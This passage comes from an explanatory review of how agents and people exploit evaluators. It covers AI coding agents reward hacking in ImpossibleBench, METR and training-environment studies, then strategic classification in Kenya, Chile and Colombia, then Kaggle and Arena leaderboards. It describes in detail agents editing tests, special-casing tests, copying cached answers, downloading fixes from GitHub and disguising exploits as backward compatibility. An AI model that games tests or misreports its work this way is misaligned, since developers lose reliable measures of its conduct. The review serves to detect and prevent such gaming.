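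Telling an agent not to exploit its tests can be less effective on complex tasks. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by exploiting the tests. On short, self-contained problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's exploitation rate from 92% to 1%. On tasks in large software projects, a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%.

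Prohibiting an exploit makes an agent less inclined to use it, but the exploit remains available and earns the same reward. In Lyu and colleagues' formula, the prohibition lowers the propensity but not the false-positive rate. Training on the public score could therefore raise the propensity again, though neither experiment tested this.

### Editing tests, reading them, or neither

Zhong and colleagues also varied access to the tests in the large software projects. Agents could edit the test files, only read them, or not see them at all.

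With full access, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other, and 76% of those in which one test required a wrong result. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or created objects that compared as equal to any text. One program counted how many times the test had called it and returned a different answer on the second call.

Read-only access to the tests prevented agents from passing by editing them. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly relied on editing the tests. It didn't prevent agents from writing code to fit particular tests.

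Hiding the tests reduced successful exploitation to nearly zero, partly because the experiment used tests whose expected answers contradicted the agent's instructions, and an agent is unlikely to guess such answers. Hiding a judge that favours long or confident answers would probably reduce exploitation less, because that preference is much easier to guess.

Score feedback can also increase exploitation. When agents could submit several times and learn about failed tests, the average pass rate on the original, solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the exploitation rate on the tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's exploitation rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

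METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a much larger difference in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's o3 exploited the evaluator in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in about 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought this was probably because o3 could see the entire scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks, but said the cause might instead be the difficulty of getting a perfect score, the nature of the tasks, or something else. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence about access than the signal-filter experiment, which used the same task in both settings.

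### Visible tests can help honest work

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, hiding the tests also made agents less successful at the ordinary tasks. An honest programmer can use tests to learn what the code should do and whether a change has broken something.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this benefit while leaving little room for exploitation. Their agents received a sequence of requests to change a software project. The project contained the tests for completed requests in one version of the experiment but not in the other. Both versions hid the tests for the current request, so an agent couldn't write code to fit them.

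The visible tests raised the success rate on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points for both models with a clean comparison, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Cuadron and Gupta give two reasons. The old tests let an agent check that earlier features still worked, and they revealed names and conventions that the next hidden tests would also use. The agents therefore learned something about the hidden evaluator from these names and conventions, but it helped them write code that fitted the project.

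Verdicts from a hidden evaluator can help honest agents too. In the main experiment, ten models worked through chains of 20 requests without feedback and completed 51% of the chains on average. When the researchers told agents that their work had failed and gave them one chance to repair it, the average rose to 59%. In a trial with two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed.

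Withholding tests and scores to prevent exploitation can also make an agent's honest work worse. Developers may be able to avoid some of this harm by showing the agent tests for behaviour it must preserve and hiding the tests that decide its score.

### Cached answers

An agent can sometimes find answers that nobody meant to show it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reviewed commercial contracts in a workspace containing files from earlier evaluations. The agents listed the files, opened the old results, repeated the expected answer for the current case word for word, and passed all 47 cases.

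Wahi then removed the old results and the agents' tools, and the pass rate fell from 100% to 68.1% (32 of 47 cases). Some of the drop may have come from losing the tools, which can also help with honest work. Across six sets of cases, the runs with access to cached answers all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

A mistake in the test set exposed the cheating. One of the 47 cases required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest reviewer would do. A perfect score therefore meant the agent had seen the answers.

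Wahi now deliberately adds impossible cases of this kind, called canaries. A canary can reveal a leak even if the developer doesn't know where the answers came from, but only if the agent uses the leaked answer for that case. It would miss an agent that copied half the answers but not the canary's, or one that recognized the canary and failed it on purpose.

### Preventing exploitation and detecting it

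Removing the cached files prevents an agent from copying them to raise its score. A canary only shows that an agent has probably copied them. This warns people that the score may be wrong, but the optimizer still benefits from the exploit unless someone acts on the warning.

An agent may attempt an exploit that the evaluator already blocks. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, therefore records separately whether the agent attempted an exploit and whether the attempt could have changed its score. For example, weakening a hidden test has no effect because the grading software replaces the edited file before running it. A developer who counted only successful exploits would miss this attempt, and the agent might succeed with the same method elsewhere.

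A developer can detect changes to the scoring code by comparing the score the agent sees with one computed by an untouched copy. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) does this for machine learning tasks in which the agent can edit the scoring program. The comparison misses exploits of errors in the original code, because both versions will accept them.

Hidden test cases can detect exploits that fit only the visible cases, but a low score on them doesn't prove exploitation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that an honest mistake can also make a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The paper counts a program as exploitative only if a monitor also finds copied test values or fixed answers in the code.

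A hidden score can also look normal after exploitation. In the Russian text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers to the public examples, scoring 1.00 on those and 0.97 on the hidden ones. When the prohibition stopped it from copying, it scored 0.97 on both. The hidden score was the same either way, and ordinary overfitting could have caused the three-point gap between the public and hidden scores.

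The choice of hidden cases also affects how much of the loss a test detects. In the signal-filter experiment, the exposed programs' scores fell by an average of 0.045 on new signals of the same types and by 0.083 on the shifted signals. A hidden test set that resembled the visible one would have revealed only about half of the loss on shifted signals.

Inspecting the code can reveal exploits that don't show up in scores, but it is less reliable on large projects. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to find programs that had passed contradictory or incorrect tests. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cases on short problems but only 42% to 65% in large software projects. In one case they missed, an agent had been asked to replace outdated settings but wrote code that still gave the old ones priority, because the faulty test required it. The agent described this as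 backward compatibility, and the model checking the code accepted the explanation.

An agent that can't see the answers can still learn what the evaluator rewards, as the policies trained against hidden judges did from rewards alone. Wahi describes an optimizer that rewrote another agent's instructions. It noticed that the judge favoured certain keywords and told the agent to include them in every explanation. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, although the agent had become no more precise at finding problems in the contracts.

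## Studies of people facing secret, published and unpredictable rules

Banks, welfare offices and inspectors also have to decide how much to reveal about how they judge people. Secrecy makes a rule harder to exploit, but it also makes people's responses harder to predict, and a bank needs to predict those responses if it wants to account for manipulation.

### Why a bank might publish its rule

Research on strategic classification studies applicants who spend money or effort changing their features to get a favourable decision. The decision-maker, such as a bank, anticipates this and chooses a rule that will still work after applicants respond. Most of this research assumes that applicants know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank that designs its rule this way but keeps it secret, so applicants estimate it from their friends'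 results or from advice online. In Germany, for example, a campaign gathered data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit score.

Let f be the bank's rule and f̂ the applicants' estimate of it, and let err(f, f̂) be the share of applicants the bank misjudges when they respond to f̂. Ghalme and colleagues define

$$\text{price of opacity}=\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f).$$

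If this is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

Suppose natural credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only applicants with at least 60 would repay a loan. Anyone can add up to 10 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards, and will do so if it gets them a loan. The bank therefore sets its threshold at 70. If it publishes this threshold, everyone with a natural score between 60 and 70 moves up to 70 and nobody below 60 can reach it, so the bank lends to exactly the applicants who would repay.

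If the threshold is secret and applicants believe it is 69, those between 60 and 69 move up to 69 and stop, and those between 69 and 70 do nothing. The bank rejects all of them, although they would all have repaid. The real rule and the estimate disagree about only 1% of natural scores, but the price of opacity is 10 percentage points. The small error has a large effect because applicants manipulate their scores only as much as they think they need to, so they gather just below the real threshold.

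Ghalme and colleagues prove that in this model, applicants' mistaken estimate of the rule can only change a decision from approval to rejection. In their experiments with data on loan requests, secrecy could especially harm applicants with few social connections, who have fewer results to learn from.

The price of opacity can also be negative. If the bank in the example ignored manipulation and set its threshold at 60, publishing it would let in everyone between 50 and 60. If applicants instead believed the threshold was 59, they would raise their scores only to 59, and the bank would make no mistakes. So in this example secrecy helps a bank that has ignored manipulation but hurts one that has allowed for it. Both cases assume that each applicant gets one try. An applicant who could reapply would soon find the real threshold.

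### Revealing part of a rule

A firm can also disclose its rule only partly. In Hikri and Rosenfeld's *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the firm announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one, without saying how likely each one is. Applicants prepare for the worst case, so they change their features only if the new features would satisfy every rule in the set and the change is worth the effort.

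For example, a firm might announce that its coding interview will cover either problem solving or algorithms, but not both. Suppose an applicant is 10 points below the pass mark in each subject and can make up at most 15 points in total. If the firm says it will test algorithms, the applicant studies algorithms and passes. If the firm doesn't say which subject it will test, the applicant would need 20 points to be sure of passing, and gives up. Someone who is five points short in each subject would need only 10, and so prepares for both.

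Ambiguity makes the firm's decisions more accurate if most of the applicants who give up because of it are unqualified, and less accurate if most are qualified. A firm could stop all manipulation by announcing a rule together with its exact opposite, but qualified applicants who needed to prepare would then give up too. Hikri and Rosenfeld find that the best amount of ambiguity generally lies between full disclosure and none. For a given rule, announcing more possible rules alongside it never makes it easier for qualified applicants to be sure of passing, and can make it harder.

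The right amount of ambiguity can even make the firm more accurate than it could be if nobody manipulated anything. Two simple tests together define a more complex standard than either one alone, and applicants who prepare for both sort themselves by that standard. Making only the pass mark ambiguous has a much more limited effect.

These results depend on applicants refusing to gamble. If the firm chose the subject by tossing a coin, someone who prepared only for algorithms would pass half the time, and many people would accept those odds. A policy in training responds to its average reward, so this kind of ambiguity should deter it less than a cautious person.

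### Paying people in Kenya to look rich

The models give different answers about whether publishing a rule helps, because that depends on how well people can guess a secret one. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyan lenders choose borrowers by analysing how applicants use their phones, which gives applicants a reason to change their habits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded participants' phone use and paid them each week based on it.

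The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks the app offered participants a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and in others they had no incentive. The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change, so someone who earns β for each extra unit changes the behaviour by β/c, where c measures how hard it is to change. With payments in cents, the estimates of c were 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. At one cent each, people would send roughly 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls.

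An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best predict a person's characteristic y from their normal behaviour x. Björkegren and colleagues' estimator predicts y from the behaviour people will show once the rule rewards it. With a single behaviour, it chooses α and β to minimize the average of

$$\left(y-\alpha-\beta\left(x+\frac{\beta}{c}\right)\right)^2.$$

If c were the same for everyone, manipulation would raise every payment by the same amount, and the estimator could cancel this by lowering α. Manipulation does damage because c differs between people. Participants at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. These differences matter most for behaviours that are easy to change, so the estimator tends to give such behaviours less weight. For predicting income, the ordinary rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and deducted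 0.40 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule paid 0.54 cents for each call made, deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent, and paid 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners or intelligent people. The researchers randomly assigned the target, the type of rule, and whether participants saw the rule. In the secret condition, participants learned only the target and the maximum reward. In the published condition, they also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Nobody who had seen the formula for a target later faced the secret condition for that target.

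The table shows the typical error across all targets, meaning the root mean squared difference between what a rule paid and what the researchers wanted it to pay. It covers 1,344 person-weeks with secret rules and about 2,500 with published ones.

| Rule | Secret | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Replacing a secret ordinary rule with a published adjusted one would increase a firm's error by only 9%. The difference between the two published rules was statistically significant, but the difference between the two secret ones could be due to chance.

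Publication made even the adjusted rule less accurate, unlike in the first bank example. This is probably because participants were bad at guessing the secret rules. In the secret condition, only 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% in the published condition. When the target was a high income, people who didn't know the rule seem to have sent more texts and made fewer calls, although the rule rewarded the opposite. These changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but they suggest that secrecy protects a rule best when it would surprise people.

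The experiment shows the immediate effect of publishing a rule. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and participants learned what they had earned only after it ended. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long a rule would stay secret if people could try repeatedly and compare their payments.

The 23% may also be unusually high. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they preferred targets for which the ordinary and adjusted rules differed enough to compare. This tends to select rules sensitive to manipulation. The rules were also weak predictors even in ordinary weeks, when phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence.

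### Secrecy combined with retraining

Companies that keep a rule secret often also retrain it to adjust when people start to exploit it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case where retraining fails. An ordinary regression on three behaviours had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the manipulated data shifted weight to other behaviours, which people then manipulated, and the error was about 1,500. The next retraining brought back almost exactly the first rule, and the rules were still alternating after 1,000 rounds. The adjusted rule had an error of about 7 from the start.

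The researchers chose these numbers to show how bad the problem can get, and the simulated people responded perfectly to every new rule. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did nearly as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds, then slowly got worse. Retraining goes wrong because each new rule is the best response to how people behaved under the last one, whereas the adjusted rule accounts for how people will respond to the rule itself.

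### Inspecting fish markets in Chile

People can know a rule without knowing when anyone will check. Every September, Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, while it reproduces. In 2015 the national fisheries agency let researchers set its inspection schedule, and *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports the results.

Chilean fish vendors travel in groups, called circuits, between outdoor markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of these on a consistent schedule and 44 on days that varied from week to week. Separately, inspectors visited 34 of the 83 circuits twice a week and the other 49 once. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To find out what vendors did when no inspector was present, the researchers sent mystery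 shoppers, who visited stalls about 900 times and tried to buy hake.

Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with untreated markets. Predictable ones reduced it by 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Weekly inspections reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly ones by only 7, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

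Vendors who could predict the visits moved their illegal sales to other days and markets. This explanation is less certain than the overall effect, because the agency itself chose which market in a circuit to visit. Vendors also learned to deceive inspectors. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind their price board. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, an excuse that inspectors often accepted. Many of these vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls with freezers were no more likely than others to sell "frozen" hake.

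In inspected areas, few vendors hid or froze their hake at the beginning of the month, but by the end nearly 70% of the stalls still selling it did one or the other. After a fourth inspection, almost every vendor still selling hake did. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, about 4% of vendors hid or froze their hake, presumably because they had heard about the inspections from others. No vendors in uninspected markets farther away did.

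An inspector who counted only the fish on display would have overestimated the program's success. In markets with inspections alone, open sales of fresh hake fell by 18 points, but sales in any form fell by only 13, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### What vendors learn from an inspection

A vendor learns from each inspection that inspections happen, which discourages selling. The vendor also learns where inspectors look and which excuses they accept, which makes selling safer. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model combines these two effects.

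Suppose a day's hake sales earn a vendor 1 unit of profit, a fine costs 18, and hiding the fish costs 0.1. These are close to the values in their simulations. If inspectors fine everyone they find selling openly, an open seller breaks even when the chance of an inspection is 1/18, or 5.6%. Once the vendor can hide the fish from 70% of inspections, the break-even chance p satisfies

$$1-0.1-18\times0.3\times p=0,$$

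which gives p = 16.7%. The agency now has to inspect three times as often to deter the same vendor.

More frequent inspections speed up both kinds of learning. In the simulations, more frequent inspections worked better at first, worse for a while, and better again in the long run, when vendors had little left to learn about evading them. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that agencies can do better by holding back some inspections. Their data clearly show that vendors learned to evade inspections, but only weakly support the claim that frequent visits made inspections less effective. The ban also lasted only a month.

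In the same model, unpredictability helps when the agency has enough inspection capacity. If the chances of inspection in two markets add up to more than about 33%, the agency can deter even skilled vendors in both, and it should make its visits unpredictable. With less capacity, spreading inspections evenly deters skilled vendors in neither market, but the agency may still be able to deter them in one by concentrating its visits there. The economist Edward Lazear made a similar argument in 2006 about traffic police and school exams. He argued that when police are scarce, announcing where they are at least stops people speeding on those roads, and that when students find learning difficult, announcing what a test covers at least gets them to learn that part.

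Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also cite work by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer as part of a literature suggesting that opaque and unpredictable incentives can reduce gaming. One practical drawback of unpredictability in Chile was that inspectors had to be on call for longer.

The researchers also tested a campaign in which the agency used letters, flyers and posters to ask shoppers in some areas not to buy hake in September. This reduced sales in any form by about 13 points, roughly as much as inspections did and with a similar margin of error. Vendors in areas that received only this campaign didn't start hiding or freezing their fish. The campaign made selling hake less profitable by reducing demand, which vendors couldn't restore by hiding fish from inspectors.

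### A poverty score in Colombia

Researchers controlled who knew what in Chile and Kenya, but in Colombia the government released the scoring formula. From 1994, municipalities interviewed families about their housing, education, income and possessions, and a computer program turned the answers into a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. City families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003.

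Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, the distribution of scores dropped sharply exactly at the threshold of 47, with many more families just below it than just above. Camacho and Conover couldn't distinguish this gap from zero in the earlier data, and it grew in the years after 1998. Separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie about eligibility, show no such gap, so changes in the economy probably don't explain it.

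Most of the manipulators seem to have changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, the results mostly matched the original scores, and the gap at 47 was still there. They also looked for places where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month, and found about 415,000 people with suspicious records. Of these, 97% had scores below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but all had the same schooling, earnings and possessions and a score of 31, apparently because somebody had found a set of answers that worked and reused it.

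*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the Kenya paper, reports that the study's published version (2011) put the manipulation at about 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

Before politicians knew the formula, they had found another way to use the system. Many people believed at first that anyone interviewed would get benefits, so local governments conducted many more interviews around elections, especially before the one in 1997. Camacho and Conover describe this as strategic but not necessarily corrupt. After 1998 there were no obvious peaks in interviews at election time.

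Municipal staff had the scoring program before the government released the formula, because they processed the interviews. They could presumably have entered invented answers and watched how the score changed. If so, they had query access for about three years, but a visible gap at 47 appeared only once they could read the formula.

The timing fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it. The government released the formula everywhere at about the same time, so there are no municipalities without it to serve as a comparison. Meanwhile, the public was learning that benefits depended on the score, which gave politicians a new reason to lower people's scores. Camacho and Conover think both changes mattered.

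Incentives clearly affected how much officials cheated. The gap at 47 was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections, where each vote mattered more. It also appeared smaller where more community organizations and newspaper readers could keep watch, although the evidence is weaker.

### Costs, fear and the number of tries

People in these studies got far less feedback than a policy gets in training. A Chilean vendor saw one or two inspections a week, while each of Lyu, Zhao and Qin's small training runs produced 76,800 rewards. But people learned more from each piece of feedback. Nearly all the vendors still selling hake after four inspections had learned to disguise it, whereas the exploits in those training runs were rewarded at least 234 times before they spread. Vendors could watch where an inspector looked, work out why it mattered and tell each other about it. A coding agent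 that reads error messages and reasons about them may learn more like a vendor than like a policy that only receives scores.

People also give something up when they change their behaviour. Kenyan participants had to make the calls they wanted credit for, which limited how far they would go even when they knew the formula. A policy loses nothing by writing a longer or more confident answer unless its developers add a penalty. Some training methods do penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point, which acts a little like the cost c in the Kenyan model. Colombian officials were in a position closer to that of software, since they could type in false answers for thousands of people with almost no effort per person.

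The Chilean result depends heavily on fear, since a failed attempt could cost a vendor two weeks' earnings. A policy whose exploit fails usually just gets a low score for that answer. To copy the Chilean approach, developers would have to penalize failed exploits much more heavily than honest mistakes, and the judge would need to tell them apart.

Some people search for exploits almost as persistently as software does. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg story about a scammer who targeted an African lender that kept its scoring rule secret. Over several months, the scammer used 30 SIM cards to generate different patterns of phone use and see which got loans. After working out the rule, the scammer took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

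## Records from competitions, leaderboards and training environments

For years, Kaggle has published the scores of competitors trying to do well on tests whose answers they can't see. With these records, we can compare what the boosting attack could achieve in theory with what competitors actually did.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle's server scores every submission on a public part and a private part of the test set, without revealing which questions are in each part. While the competition runs, teams see only their public scores. Afterwards, Kaggle releases the private scores, which decide the winners. Blum and Hardt point out that this improves the final ranking but does nothing to keep the public scores accurate.

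The private part is a held-out evaluation, so if competitors overfit the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average public score was within about two percentage points of the average private score, and was lower about as often as it was higher. One of the five exceptions had a non-random split between public and private questions. The other four had very little test data, such as 90 public questions or recordings from seven people.

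Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores. In the four accuracy-scored competitions with the most submissions, the public and private scores of the top 10% differed by at most about one point. Public scores were slightly higher than private scores in a competition about insurance purchases and slightly lower in one about speech recognition.

Some overfitting probably occurred. The researchers calculated how often a random split of the questions would produce gaps as large as those they saw. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially in the top 10%, and least common among teams' first submissions. Competitors who adapted to their scores would produce this pattern. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, and many competitors probably used similar models, which would tend to have similar gaps.

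Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, reviewed 15 years of competitions and put the average difference between public and private scores at 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. In a competition with public scores from 50% to 90%, that would be two to four percentage points. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so it includes bad luck as well as overfitting.

The gap between public and private scores also reflects changes in the world between the two tests. In the M5 competition, teams forecast Walmart's daily sales, first for a public period and then for a later private one. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05, which improved their public scores. They expected sales to rise in June, as in previous years, but the pattern didn't hold in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the ranking, while others that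 hadn't used a multiplier rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The multiplier would also have improved scores on a private test from the same period as the public one, so a small gap between the two scores doesn't prove that nobody exploited the evaluator.

### Why competitors overfitted so little

The insurance competition received 24,532 submissions and had 59,657 public questions. With that many submissions, the boosting attack could gain about 20 points on unpredictable true-or-false questions. The bound for submissions written in advance allows an error of only 1.1 points, close to the gap the top submissions actually had.

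Submission limits may be part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it. Kaggle usually allows each team only a few submissions a day, so probably no single team made all those submissions. But five a day for two months is 300, which would be enough to gain about ten points on a test with 3,171 true-or-false questions, the number of public questions in the speech competition.

Competitors also had little reason to attack the public score, because only the private one could win them a prize. Lubos Motl's team came close to attacking the public score in a physics competition about the Higgs boson. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise that score. It came first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one, among nearly 2,000 participants.

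A competitor who picks the higher-scoring of two models also overfits less if the models are similar, because luck has less effect on the difference between their scores. If two models disagree on 5% of 10,000 true-or-false questions, luck typically shifts that difference by about 0.2 percentage points. For two lists of random answers, which disagree on about half of the questions, the shift is about 0.7 points.

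The records can't show how much each of these explanations accounts for, because they include no comparison group of competitions without public scores or submission limits.

An automated optimizer would have fewer of these restraints. It faces a submission limit only if someone enforces one, and training runs make a huge number of attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that generated over 100 million in four weeks. An optimizer rewarded for the public score also has no incentive to improve the private one. Similarity would still restrain a policy somewhat, because all its answers come from one model, but an attack program can make its submissions arbitrarily different.

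Small test sets with many users are at risk of overfitting even without a deliberate attack. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, the organizers of the ARC Prize, a visual puzzle competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organizers acknowledged the risk. Even if competitors had written all 10,000 submissions before seeing any scores, the bound for 100 questions would allow an error of 25 points. Each puzzle has many possible answers, which probably offers some protection.

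### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also exploit a hidden evaluator by submitting several candidates and publishing the best score. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers to their prompt. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

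For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues sampled the site from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. The site didn't require developers to publish these results, so a developer could test many variants and release only the best one.

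Suppose a developer submits K identical models. Each gets its true score plus some luck, which depends on the users and prompts it happens to meet. If the luck has a standard deviation of σ, the highest score is too high on average by

$$\sigma\cdot\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)],$$

where the Z's are independent standard normal variables. The second factor is about 0.56 for two models, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. If σ is ten points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the voters or their prompts, because picking the highest score automatically picks good luck. The choice of one model out of 27 uses less than five bits of information.

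Singh and colleagues simulated this with variants of differing skill. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. By the formula above, the first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants' scores, and the second only about 27. The gain therefore depends more on the assumed spread than on the number of variants.

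The researchers also ran a small live experiment. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck could easily explain the 17-point difference. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That difference is harder to attribute to luck alone, so voters may really have preferred one version.

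*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a sample of 4,676 matches to estimate the gain from selecting among 27 variants at 32 to 56 points, depending on the scoring setup. The gain should be smaller on the live site, where the median model had 3,464 votes of its own at launch. Nobody outside the companies and the site knows what Meta's private variants scored, so the actual gain is unknown.

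Selection can inflate scores even when nobody tests in private. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that ranking a fixed set of models by their scores on held-out tasks favours lucky ones, even if each model takes the test only once. The winner's score on a Kaggle private test is therefore likely to be slightly too high.

### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. The site's operators wrote that the simulation behind the 100-point figure used an arbitrary spread. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of votes against an equal rival from 50% to 51.6%. That estimate implies a σ of about five points, roughly half of what the margins of error in the live experiment suggest. The operators also wrote that any developer could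 test variants privately, under a policy public since March 2024.

The operators' main argument was that selection bias disappears as new votes arrive. This is true of inflation caused by luck, because the new votes don't depend on the old ones. If the site averaged 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, that inflation would halve. Using only the new votes would remove it, just as Kaggle's private scores remove the inflation from overfitting to the public ones.

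New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from voters' tastes, such as when users prefer one of 27 variants because it flatters them. The operators call it "a positive thing" for developers to find the variant that people like best, according to The Decoder. Selecting a variant this way becomes an exploit if readers take the score as a measure of something other than preference, such as accuracy.

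Developers can also train for those tastes directly. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, which has similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not apply to human voters. But developers who run private tests on the site do receive some of the conversations as well as a score.

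Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a version customized to appeal to human voters. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly released version to the site and tightened their rules.

Under the policy Arena published on April 30, 2026, developers can still test several variants in private, and only they receive the results. If a developer later releases one of these models, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers who want a score listed shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger rules, including publication of every variant's score and a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time, but the 2026 policy includes neither of these.

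### Accidental leaks from training environments

A training environment can reveal the answers by accident, whereas Kaggle and Arena reveal scores on purpose. An environment combines a task, the files and tools an agent can use, and a grader. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. The researchers checked the logs every one to three days and merged 305 fixes into the code repositories of 114 environments.

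Many of those fixes dealt with crashes or grading mistakes rather than leaks. In 60 repositories, at least one fix stopped the environment from showing agents some form of the reference answer, such as the correct solution, the rubric or the names of hidden tests. This figure doesn't measure how many agents exploited the leaks or how much they gained.

Most of these leaks came through ordinary messages to the agent. Some environments included answers in error messages or in metadata attached to a tool's output. SWE-rebench V2, a set of programming tasks, responded to every failed submission by listing the hidden tests by name and showing whether each had passed. It now returns only whether the submission was correct, its score and some counts.

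Programming tasks often leaked their solutions through the project's version history. Developers usually build such a task from a real project as it stood just before someone fixed a bug. Two environments had copied the entire history, including the later fix, so an agent could look it up. In another environment, the finished code was available on the project's main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks.

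After the developers removed the history from one of these environments, OpenSWE, some agents downloaded the answers from the internet instead. In one check, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the proposed fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The agents chose whether to download, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but such a large difference is hard to explain without the downloaded answers. Zarov and colleagues then restricted which websites and pages agents could reach. Blocking entire websites wasn't enough, because some package registries that agents needed for their ordinary work also hosted later versions of the same project.

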